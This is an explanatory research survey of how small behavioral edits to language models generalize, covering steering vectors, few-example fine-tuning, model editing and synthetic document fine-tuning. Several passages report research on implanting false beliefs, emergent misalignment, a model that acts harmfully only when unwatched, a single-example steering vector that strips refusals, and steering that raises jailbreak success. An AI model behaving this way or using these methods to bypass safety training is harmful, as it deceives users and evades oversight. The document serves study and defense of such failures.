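# How far small behavioral edits to language models generalize: steering vectors, few-example fine-tuning, model editing and prompts

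## What is a low-data behavioral edit, and what would make it shallow?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and afterwards they often want to change its behavior slightly, for example so that it refuses a certain kind of request or gives a new fact in place of an outdated one. Retraining the whole model would cost far too much, so they make a *behavioral edit*, a deliberate change to what a trained model does without training it again from the start. An edit is *low-data* when developers build it from between one and a few thousand examples.

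A developer who writes twenty sample answers to change a model's behavior wants the new behavior to appear in thousands of conversations unlike any of the twenty. It only sometimes does, and occasionally much else about the model's behavior changes too. Researchers often call the disappointing edits "shallow", but they use the word for at least four different findings, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

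### Inside a model

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The weights are arranged in a stack of *layers*. Each layer in turn computes a new list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*. The model converts the final layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text, so the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest.

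*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, today's leading models have a trillion or more weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. *Post-training* then uses much smaller datasets to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training is *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen dataset. A customer can later fine-tune the model again.

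Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

in which γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the *rank*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 1 hold 8,192 between them. Across the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, a rank-1 addition comes to about three million trainable numbers. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Their yardstick was log loss, a score for how well the model predicts the text of the dataset, and two models with equal log loss on one dataset can still behave differently on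 other inputs.

### Four methods

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of adapting a model by where they act. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the internal activations. Model editing also changes the weights, but it computes a targeted change instead of training toward one.

| Method | What it changes | What data it needs | Lasting, or applied at every use? |
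|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Activations, while the model runs | One pair of contrasting prompts, or an average over many pairs | Applied at every use |
| Few-example fine-tuning | Weights, either all of them or a LoRA addition | From about ten sample answers to a few thousand | Lasting; a separate LoRA addition can come off again |
| Model editing | Selected weights | One statement per fact: subject, old answer, new answer | Lasting |
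| Prompt prefix | The input | An instruction or a few examples; learned vectors need a training set | Applied at every use |

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that show its opposite, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's to get a direction, v. While the model answers, the researcher adds αv to each activation at that layer. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes toward the opposite behavior. Other methods find the direction by optimization or pick it from a learned dictionary of directions.

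Model editing changes the association between a subject and an answer. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example throughout, the best temperature for baking a cake. The method computes a weight change that replaces the old answer, 350°F, with a false one, 450°F. A claim with several parts has to be entered as several sentences, each linking one subject to one answer.

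OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the right number varies greatly with the task. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, but anyone with the weights of an open model can still fine-tune it in the same way.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) is a borderline case. A language model writes many documents, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers, as if a chosen claim were true, and the developer fine-tunes on them. Slocum and colleagues expanded a description of a few paragraphs into 40,000 documents, which they mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A person supplies very little, but the training set is far larger than a few thousand examples, so any comparison with the four methods in the table has to account for its size.

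### What an edit can do well or badly

An edit can succeed on one measure and fail on another, so it helps to keep four of them apart.

*Reach* is how far the intended change appears in related situations that the edit never covered. It mostly concerns behavior on *off-distribution* inputs, which differ from those the developer used to build the edit in topic, format, language, task or length of conversation. *Resistance* is whether the change holds when someone challenges the model or asks it to reconsider. *Persistence* is whether the change survives further training. *Spillover* is change in behavior that the edit was not meant to affect.

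The same change in behavior can be reach or spillover, depending on what the edit was for. Suppose a developer teaches an assistant caution about medicine and it also becomes cautious about law. That is reach if the developer wanted caution in general, and spillover if they wanted it only in medicine. We can't tell which it is from measurements alone, without knowing the edit's purpose. Ostermann and colleagues draw a similar distinction between generalization, where an adaptation extends to settings absent from training, and specificity, where it leaves unrelated behavior unchanged.

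They also list reversibility, which is how easily a developer can undo the change and is different from persistence. A steering vector is perfectly reversible, because switching it off restores the original model, but it is persistent only if it still works after someone fine-tunes the model. In the table, "lasting" means only that nobody has to reapply the edit at every use. A few hours of further training may still erase a lasting weight change.

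Slocum and colleagues give the most explicit definition of depth for edited facts. They call it *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and divide it into three parts.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related contexts. Repeating "450°F" when asked for the baking temperature is weak evidence of this. The test tasks therefore rely on the fact without mentioning it: writing code for a smart oven, describing a commercial bakery's safety rules, or roughly estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

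The second part is robustness to challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

The third part concerns the model's internal representations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that can be trained on a model's activations to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. If the probe classifies an implanted claim as true, the claim's internal representation resembles that of real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, searching for any single direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts.

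Generality is close to reach, and robustness is close to resistance. The definition leaves out persistence and spillover. The internal criterion needs the most care because, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, a probe that can pick out an implanted claim does not show that the model disbelieves it. For example, synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may respond to a trace of that. In their experiments, SDF often satisfied all three parts of the definition where prompting and model editing did not, but a single edit can satisfy some parts and fail others. One model trained with SDF on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but still identified it as false when they asked it to criticize a text.

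These tests were designed for facts, and Slocum and colleagues leave values and norms to future work. A truth probe can't classify "admit uncertainty" or "refuse dangerous requests" because they aren't claims. But we can fairly easily test whether a model applies such behaviors in related contexts and maintains them when challenged.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers who call a change shallow may mean that it acts only on the first words of an answer, occupies only a small part of the model, is undone by a little further training, or fails in new situations. This report uses *shallow edit* only in the last sense, for an edit that succeeds on inputs like its own data but lacks reach. None of the other three findings implies a lack of reach.

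A change to a model's behavior at only a few positions in the text can cover many topics. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had changed the choice of tokens mainly at the very start of a reply. This leaves a specific weakness, which is that if an attacker supplies the opening of a compliant answer, the model tends to carry on from there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models in these terms. Yet when Qi and colleagues forced models without any safety training to begin with a short refusal, most of what followed was harmless, on a test set that spans 11 kinds of harm.

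The size of the change inside the model is no better a guide. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. Training on such a narrow set of bad examples sometimes produces broadly harmful behavior, called *emergent misalignment*. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. After rank-1 LoRA, the smallest change they tried, 10.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They interpret this to mean that a very small change lacks the capacity for a solution specific to the coding task, so training strengthens a broad "bad character" direction that the model already has, which also lowers the training loss.

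The experiment shows that changing a small part of a model can have a broad effect, but it doesn't establish a rule that small changes spread. The 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the same model showed no such peak at low rank, and when Drake and Eberstadt used openly harmful medical advice instead of flawed code, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion version gave about 22% misaligned answers. A large change doesn't guarantee broad misalignment either. Full fine-tuning on the flawed code updated every weight and left the rate of misaligned answers near zero, although the model often replied to the unrelated questions in code.

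The word "superficial" causes a similar confusion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons researchers have called adaptation superficial: it takes few examples, few parameters, or only a prompt. All three are about how little it takes to bring out a behavior, not where the behavior will then appear.

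An edit that is easily undone lacks persistence, but it can still be very broad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the measured misalignment to 0.1%, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

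We don't yet know how general that collapse is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw the same thing in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, where about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to restore good behavior. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. Their experiment used a different model and different data, so it does not refute the OpenAI result, but it makes the number of corrective examples hard to interpret on its own. The logical point needs only one clear case, so it does not depend on how common such cases are.

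People run these meanings together partly because some of them do seem to share causes. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning in their controlled settings rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few steps of further training could revive the capabilities it had covered, so a small internal change did go together with easy undoing. Qi and colleagues likewise attribute the ease of undoing safety training to its concentration in the first tokens. These links are empirical and may not hold for every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classifies accounts in which safety training leaves the internal representations partly unchanged as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not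 as settled explanations. Even a firm link between small internal changes and easy undoing would not establish an edit's reach.

### Twenty medical examples

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit uncertainty. She writes 20 examples, all medical. In each, a user asks a question that the assistant would otherwise have answered with unfounded confidence, such as one about a rare drug interaction. In the sample answer, the assistant says it is not sure and explains why. After she fine-tunes the assistant on these examples, it handles a 21st question of the same sort as she hoped.

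She meant to teach the rule "admit uncertainty when unsure", but "hedge on medical questions" and "open with a phrase of doubt" fit all 20 examples equally well. An assistant that learned the last rule might express doubt and then recommend a wrong dose in full detail. Neither the training data nor a thousand more medical questions like those in it can distinguish among these rules.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models can differ widely on other data, and which one the procedure produces may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. The paper demonstrates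 the effect in image recognition, medical prediction and language systems, all of which predate today's assistants. The developer should therefore repeat her edit with several different seeds. If the runs agree on medicine but disagree on law, her 20 examples did not determine how the edited model behaves on law.

She can narrow the choice through the data. Adding medical questions that the assistant reliably gets right, each with a plain and confident answer, would rule out "hedge on medical questions". It would not rule out "hedge on obscure medical questions". For the rest she needs tests:

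- Legal questions, some with settled answers and some obscure. The rule she intended predicts hedging on the obscure ones. The medical rule predicts none at all.
- A coding task with tools, in which the assistant runs commands over many steps. Admitting uncertainty takes a different form here, such as reporting that a fix is untested, and no phrase from the 20 examples will serve.
- The same questions in another language. Results on refusal suggest that the language an edit comes from can matter as much as the one it is for: in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), an internal direction found in English worked in every language tested, while directions found in Bashkir and Tajik worked in none.
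- Push-back from the user. If somebody writes "just give me the number", the assistant should hold its ground on the obscure dose. If somebody pastes in the manufacturer's leaflet, it should drop the caveat. A fixed medical hedge would survive both, so a test with pressure alone would make the wrong rule look good.
- Later fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as customer-service conversations. This measures persistence, and she has to run the other tests both before and after it, since otherwise she cannot tell a habit that disappeared from one that was never there.

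Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) describe the closest real experiment in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to attach a numerical confidence to each answer, using questions from general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. To set the target confidence for each question, they sampled the model's answer repeatedly and measured how often the answers agreed. The training data therefore contained both high and low confidence in every subject, an advantage over the developer's 20 examples, which contain only doubt.

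The skill partly carried over to new subjects. The main measure was the probability that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-4.1-mini, this probability rose by 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects and by 0.05 in the new subjects; in law it rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in medicine and law but widened on the questions about misconceptions.

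Training carried over less well to a new question format than to a new subject. Steyvers and colleagues asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on numerical ratings did not reliably improve these comparisons, nor did training on comparisons reliably improve the ratings, although both seem to draw on the same knowledge. Training on both at once improved both in GPT-4.1-mini. It also improved Llama's ratings in the new subjects, but left that model worse at comparisons there than training on comparisons alone.

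## How far does a steering vector carry a behavior?

A steering vector pushes activations in the same direction whatever the user asks, so it carries a behavior to a new topic only if that push also produces the behavior there. Some vectors generalize easily, including a few that researchers built from a single example. Others steer the model away from the intended behavior on a third or more of the inputs most similar to their training data.

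### Making and applying a vector

The most widely used recipe for subtracting average activations is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow it in four steps:

1. They take a question with two possible answers, A and B. One answer shows the behavior and the other does not, and they shuffle which letter goes with which.
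2. They run the model on the question once with each letter appended, and record the activation at that letter.
3. They average the differences over all n questions, which gives v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]. Here xᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers.
4. To steer, they replace h with h + αv.

Both runs contain the same question, so the subtraction cancels most of what is specific to that question. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on held-out questions and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They add the vector at the last token only, while other researchers add it at every token the model generates.

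The recipe needs little data. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviors and found that for most of them, a vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs, so further pairs of the same kind would barely have changed its direction.

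### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the developer who wants her assistant to admit uncertainty has a model whose activations each hold two numbers instead of several thousand. On medical questions, confident answers sit at (0, 0) and hedged answers at (2, 0), so her vector is v = (2, 0). Suppose also that the model hedges on a medical question whenever the first number exceeds 1. With α = 1, the vector moves a confident answer from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the model hedges.

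Suppose that on legal questions the model hedges when the *second* number exceeds 1. The vector again moves (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the model hedges no more than before. Raising α to 10 gives (20, 0), which still leaves the second number at 0 and puts the activation far from any that the model normally computes.

Most real cases would fall in between. If u is a unit vector along the axis that controls the behavior on some topic, adding αv shifts the behavior there by α(v·u). If the legal axis were at 60 degrees to v, the shift would be half as large as in medicine, and the developer could compensate by doubling α. At 120 degrees, the shift would be negative, and the vector would make legal answers *more* confident.

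She could also add legal pairs to her data. Half the differences are then (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), so they average to (1, 1). With α = 1.5, this vector takes both topics past the threshold. But each difference now has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the vector, down from 1. The later layers of a real model do not respond in this linear way, but researchers have measured the same geometry in real models.

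### Variation between inputs and between prompts

Tan and colleagues were the first to report in detail how much the effect varies between inputs. They tested 40 datasets, most of them about a persona or a behavior relevant to AI safety, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behavior, minus its raw score for the other answer, and measured how steeply this difference rose with α, a slope they call *steerability*.

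The slope varied widely between questions on every dataset. On some datasets it was negative for nearly half the questions, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. The answer format explained part of this variation. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, even though the training data balanced these features, so these vectors had evidently picked up something besides the behavior.

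They then applied vectors made from the plain prompts to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well on the plain prompts mostly worked on the changed ones too, with a correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but they were weaker on average, and some lost most of their effect. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want vectors for behavior the model does not already show. The test was also mild, since the questions stayed the same.

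### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun found two warning signs that can be seen in the training activations before steering the model. The individual differences may disagree with each other, as in the mixed medical and legal data above, or the activations with and without the behavior may overlap when projected onto the line along v. For behaviors with either sign, steering had a smaller average effect and shifted answers in the wrong direction on more questions.

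Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly worked better than the others. On about a third of test questions, the vectors still pushed the model away from the intended behavior, and the behaviors that were hard to steer were mostly hard with all seven kinds. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents these behaviors.

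Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. It correlated with steerability at about 0.76 overall. To find out why, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. There the ratio closely tracked how well v recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and had little to do with how many other features were active.

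These scores predict success on new questions from the *same* dataset, which is different from reach. In the two-dimensional example, if each group of activations has a variance of 0.5 along each axis, the medical vector has a ratio of 4/2 = 2. Adding legal pairs lowers the ratio to 2/4 = 0.5, although the new vector covers twice as many topics.

In a third study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the success of steering and the gap between positive and negative examples across 50 behaviors. They used the raw size of the gap, without adjusting for the scatter around it, and had a language model grade free-form answers, whereas the other two studies measured shifts in multiple-choice scores. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Until someone tests the same predictor on both kinds of output, its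 value for ordinary conversation is unproven.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether the model's own output stage can decode the concept. It converts a middle layer's activation directly into a next-token prediction, as if it came from the final layer, and counts how often the prediction is right. Across 24 families of simple concepts and five models, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how strongly steering worked. For the continent a place belongs to, the score peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 on Llama-8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

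Billa distinguishes three situations. If the model has not yet computed the concept at a layer, no vector will work there. If the concept is present but the output stage cannot read it, a vector made from a plain difference of averages fails, though a more complex method might succeed. If the output stage can read the concept, the difference-of-averages vector works. All of these tests used one-token completions.

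### Why traits steer better than facts

Bas and Novak also compared steering against a simple instruction to play the role, using Llama 3.1 8B for both. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the target behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
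| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

One likely reason is that a vector adds the same numbers at every token. This suits an extraverted answer, which needs roughly the same change throughout. But an answer in the voice of Marie Curie has to draw on her childhood in one sentence and her work on radioactivity in another, and adding the same numbers throughout can't supply both.

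Results on writing style fit this explanation. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 stylistic preferences. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone, which shape a whole text, were among the easiest to steer in both models they tested. Rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines, was among the hardest.

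The choice of layer may also matter. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa used a trained nonlinear reader to recover most factual answers at layer 15. The model's output stage could decode none of them there, and steering had no effect at that layer, but it worked at layer 22. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, where facts may not yet have been in a usable form. Steering at a later layer might help with single facts, but it probably wouldn't supply a whole biography. Bas and Novak's comparison covers one model and one prompt template, so it can't settle which method is better overall. That requires benchmarks that run many methods on the same tasks, such as AxBench and SteerScope.

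### Why the effect rises and then falls

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength α, the target trait grew stronger up to a moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. When α is small, the later layers respond roughly in proportion to the added vector, so increasing α strengthens the behavior. When α is large, the activation falls outside the range those layers were trained to handle, and the added vector overwhelms the information the activation carried about the user's question. The text then breaks down and no longer expresses the trait well. Across all their trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones.

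Steering a model too strongly degrades its output in stages. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Control over topic, sentiment and readability improved steadily at moderate strengths. Beyond a strength of about 2, the summaries first contained invented facts that fit the intended sentiment or topic, and then repeated words associated with it. Larger models degraded less.

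Toxicity hardly appeared until the steering strength reached 2, probably because safety training worked against it, and by then output quality was already collapsing. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced the strength needed. For Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment about as far as the vector alone did at 1.5.

### Transfer to new settings

A vector can be weak in a new setting because it encodes something specific to its training data, or because the model is hard to steer in that setting with any vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by testing vectors in every combination of training and test settings.

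In the experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a planted hint toward a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. The vectors were meant to make them mention the hint. The experiments used four kinds of hint and three question sets.

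Steering worked reliably only on the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. It raised the share of that model's answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on the general-knowledge set MMLU, 10 on the reasoning set BBH and 6 on the science set GPQA. The size of the increase depended on which questions the researchers applied the vector to. Vectors trained on another kind of hint or another question set did about as well as those trained on the matching setting. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors trained on question sets where steering had no effect still worked on GPQA.

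The method used to construct the vector mattered just as little. Four methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU, including one that targeted only a general sentence about considering the hints in the problem. When the model chose the hinted answer on MMLU, the share of cases in which it failed to mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. It chose that answer about as often as before (35% of the time, up from 32%), so the vector did not simply draw its attention to the hint.

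This is good evidence that the effect generalizes, but only within a narrow range, because every test was a multiple-choice question with a planted hint. Also, mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Steering vectors seem to transfer less well to a different task. Subbiah and colleagues extracted style vectors from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then applied them while the model wrote emails or summarized documents. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. They also used a different grader and scale for the new tasks, so part of the gap may come from the measurement.

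Combining vectors weakened their effects further. With two, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination. With four, the models expressed the requested traits barely or not at all under most methods. Much of the difficulty is in setting the strength. Adding several full-strength vectors changes the activation too much and produces incoherent text, while averaging them keeps the text coherent but applies each vector at only a fraction of its strength.

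A steering vector can also remain partly effective after the model is fine-tuned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers misaligned. The original vector reduced this to between 21% and 24%, depending on how they applied it, so about half the misalignment remained. On a separate honesty test, the vector raised the fine-tuned model's score above the original model's.

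### Vectors from a single example

CAA needs examples of the behavior, which a developer may not have if a model misbehaves only in rare situations. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) instead start from one prompt and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model is very likely, or very unlikely, to produce a chosen text. Dunefsky describes the results in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*

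One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was watching. Dunefsky and Cohan used a single prompt on which the model behaved well to find a steering vector. Adding the vector turned 93.4% of the harmless choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of the harmful choices harmless. The model's creators had tried CAA, also using only prompts on which it behaved well, but their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

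The method also transferred well when used to stop models from refusing requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one vector trained on a single harmful request made the model comply with 93.1% of harmful requests in a standard test set. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here's a step-by-step" resulted in only 30% compliance, so the vector did more than supply a compliant opening.

But success depended heavily on the example. Of 24 vectors for the smaller model Gemma-2-2B-it, the best reached 96.9%, but only three passed 70%. That best vector was chosen by its test score. The Llama result is better evidence because the researchers tuned its vector on separate prompts before testing it.

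One steering vector removed a phrase but not the behavior behind it. If someone starts Gemma's answer with a false statement, such as that Einstein was a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct itself. With steering, the model stopped writing the phrase but still switched to the correct facts, now without warning. A developer who counted only how often the phrase appeared would have wrongly concluded that steering had removed the behavior.

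Vectors trained on different examples also had very low cosine similarity to one another, much as Braun's seven prompt types produced different directions for the same behavior. Several quite different vectors can therefore have a similar effect, so a single axis for each behavior is too simple a model.

### The safety cost of unrelated steering

A vector for one behavior usually has some component along the directions that control other behaviors. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second number controlled refusal and the developer's vector was (2, −0.5). Whenever the developer used it, the assistant would hedge more and refuse a little less.

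Steering a model toward or away from one behavior can also change how well it resists *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested various behaviors and found that, depending on the behavior, steering raised the jailbreak success rate by as much as 57% or lowered it by as much as 50%. The effect followed the overlap between the vector and the model's refusal direction, but removing that overlap did not fully restore safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the damage can extend beyond refusal, with a vector from a narrow task making a model broadly misaligned.

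Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the known refusal direction is often the wrong one to remove. Their method, CAST, searches for a direction r of length 1 and subtracts the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (r·v)r

The search looks for an r that keeps the model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. The cleaned vector must still produce nearly the same steered behavior and must not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate over three steered behaviors and seven kinds of attack.

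| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The protection extended to three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had left out of the search, so r is not specific to particular jailbreaks. The cleaned vectors kept their full effect on two of the models and about 88% of it on Qwen2.5-14B. On the Llama model, they increased refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests by up to about four percentage points compared with the original vector. The main tests cover only three behaviors, chosen because they are easy to steer. *OPIUM*, another method from 2026, has the same goal and optimizes a new vector to match a safer reference on the prompts where the original fails.

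Removing the harmful component alone also disrupts other behavior. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, jailbreak success fell by only about two more points, while false refusals rose by 50 points and the steered behavior dropped well below its level in the unsteered model.

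## What does fine-tuning on a few examples teach a model?

The effect of fine-tuning can vary with the input, whereas a steering vector applies the same push every time. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn to hedge on obscure questions and answer easy ones plainly. For the same reason, the new behavior can depend on features of the training examples that the developer didn't intend to matter, such as their topic or layout.

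### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the best-known explanation of why a few examples can have such a large effect. Its *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, turning it into an assistant) teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

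"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters of these came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had a similar style. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer it to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The other models date from April 2023, so the comparison is out of date.

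Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test of how well LIMA handles prompts unlike its training data. They graded 50 answers by hand, most of them to prompts similar in format to training examples, and found 50% excellent and 12% failing. Among 20 answers to prompts with no similar training example, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. Safety was weaker. Only 13 training examples contained refusals, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

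Variety seemed to matter more than quantity. A smaller model gave better answers when fine-tuned on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions than on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose titles are all much the same kind of question. The two sources also differ in other ways, however.

### What keeps improving with more data

The hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" undefined, which makes it hard to refute. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as

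P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19.

They then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. A developer who glanced at the model's neat, step-by-step solutions after 100 examples might not notice how many were wrong.

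An automated judge made the same mistake. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of a set of school math problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings are therefore poor evidence for the hypothesis on questions that have a right answer.

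### Measuring how much an adaptation adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to rescue the hypothesis by making it precise. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

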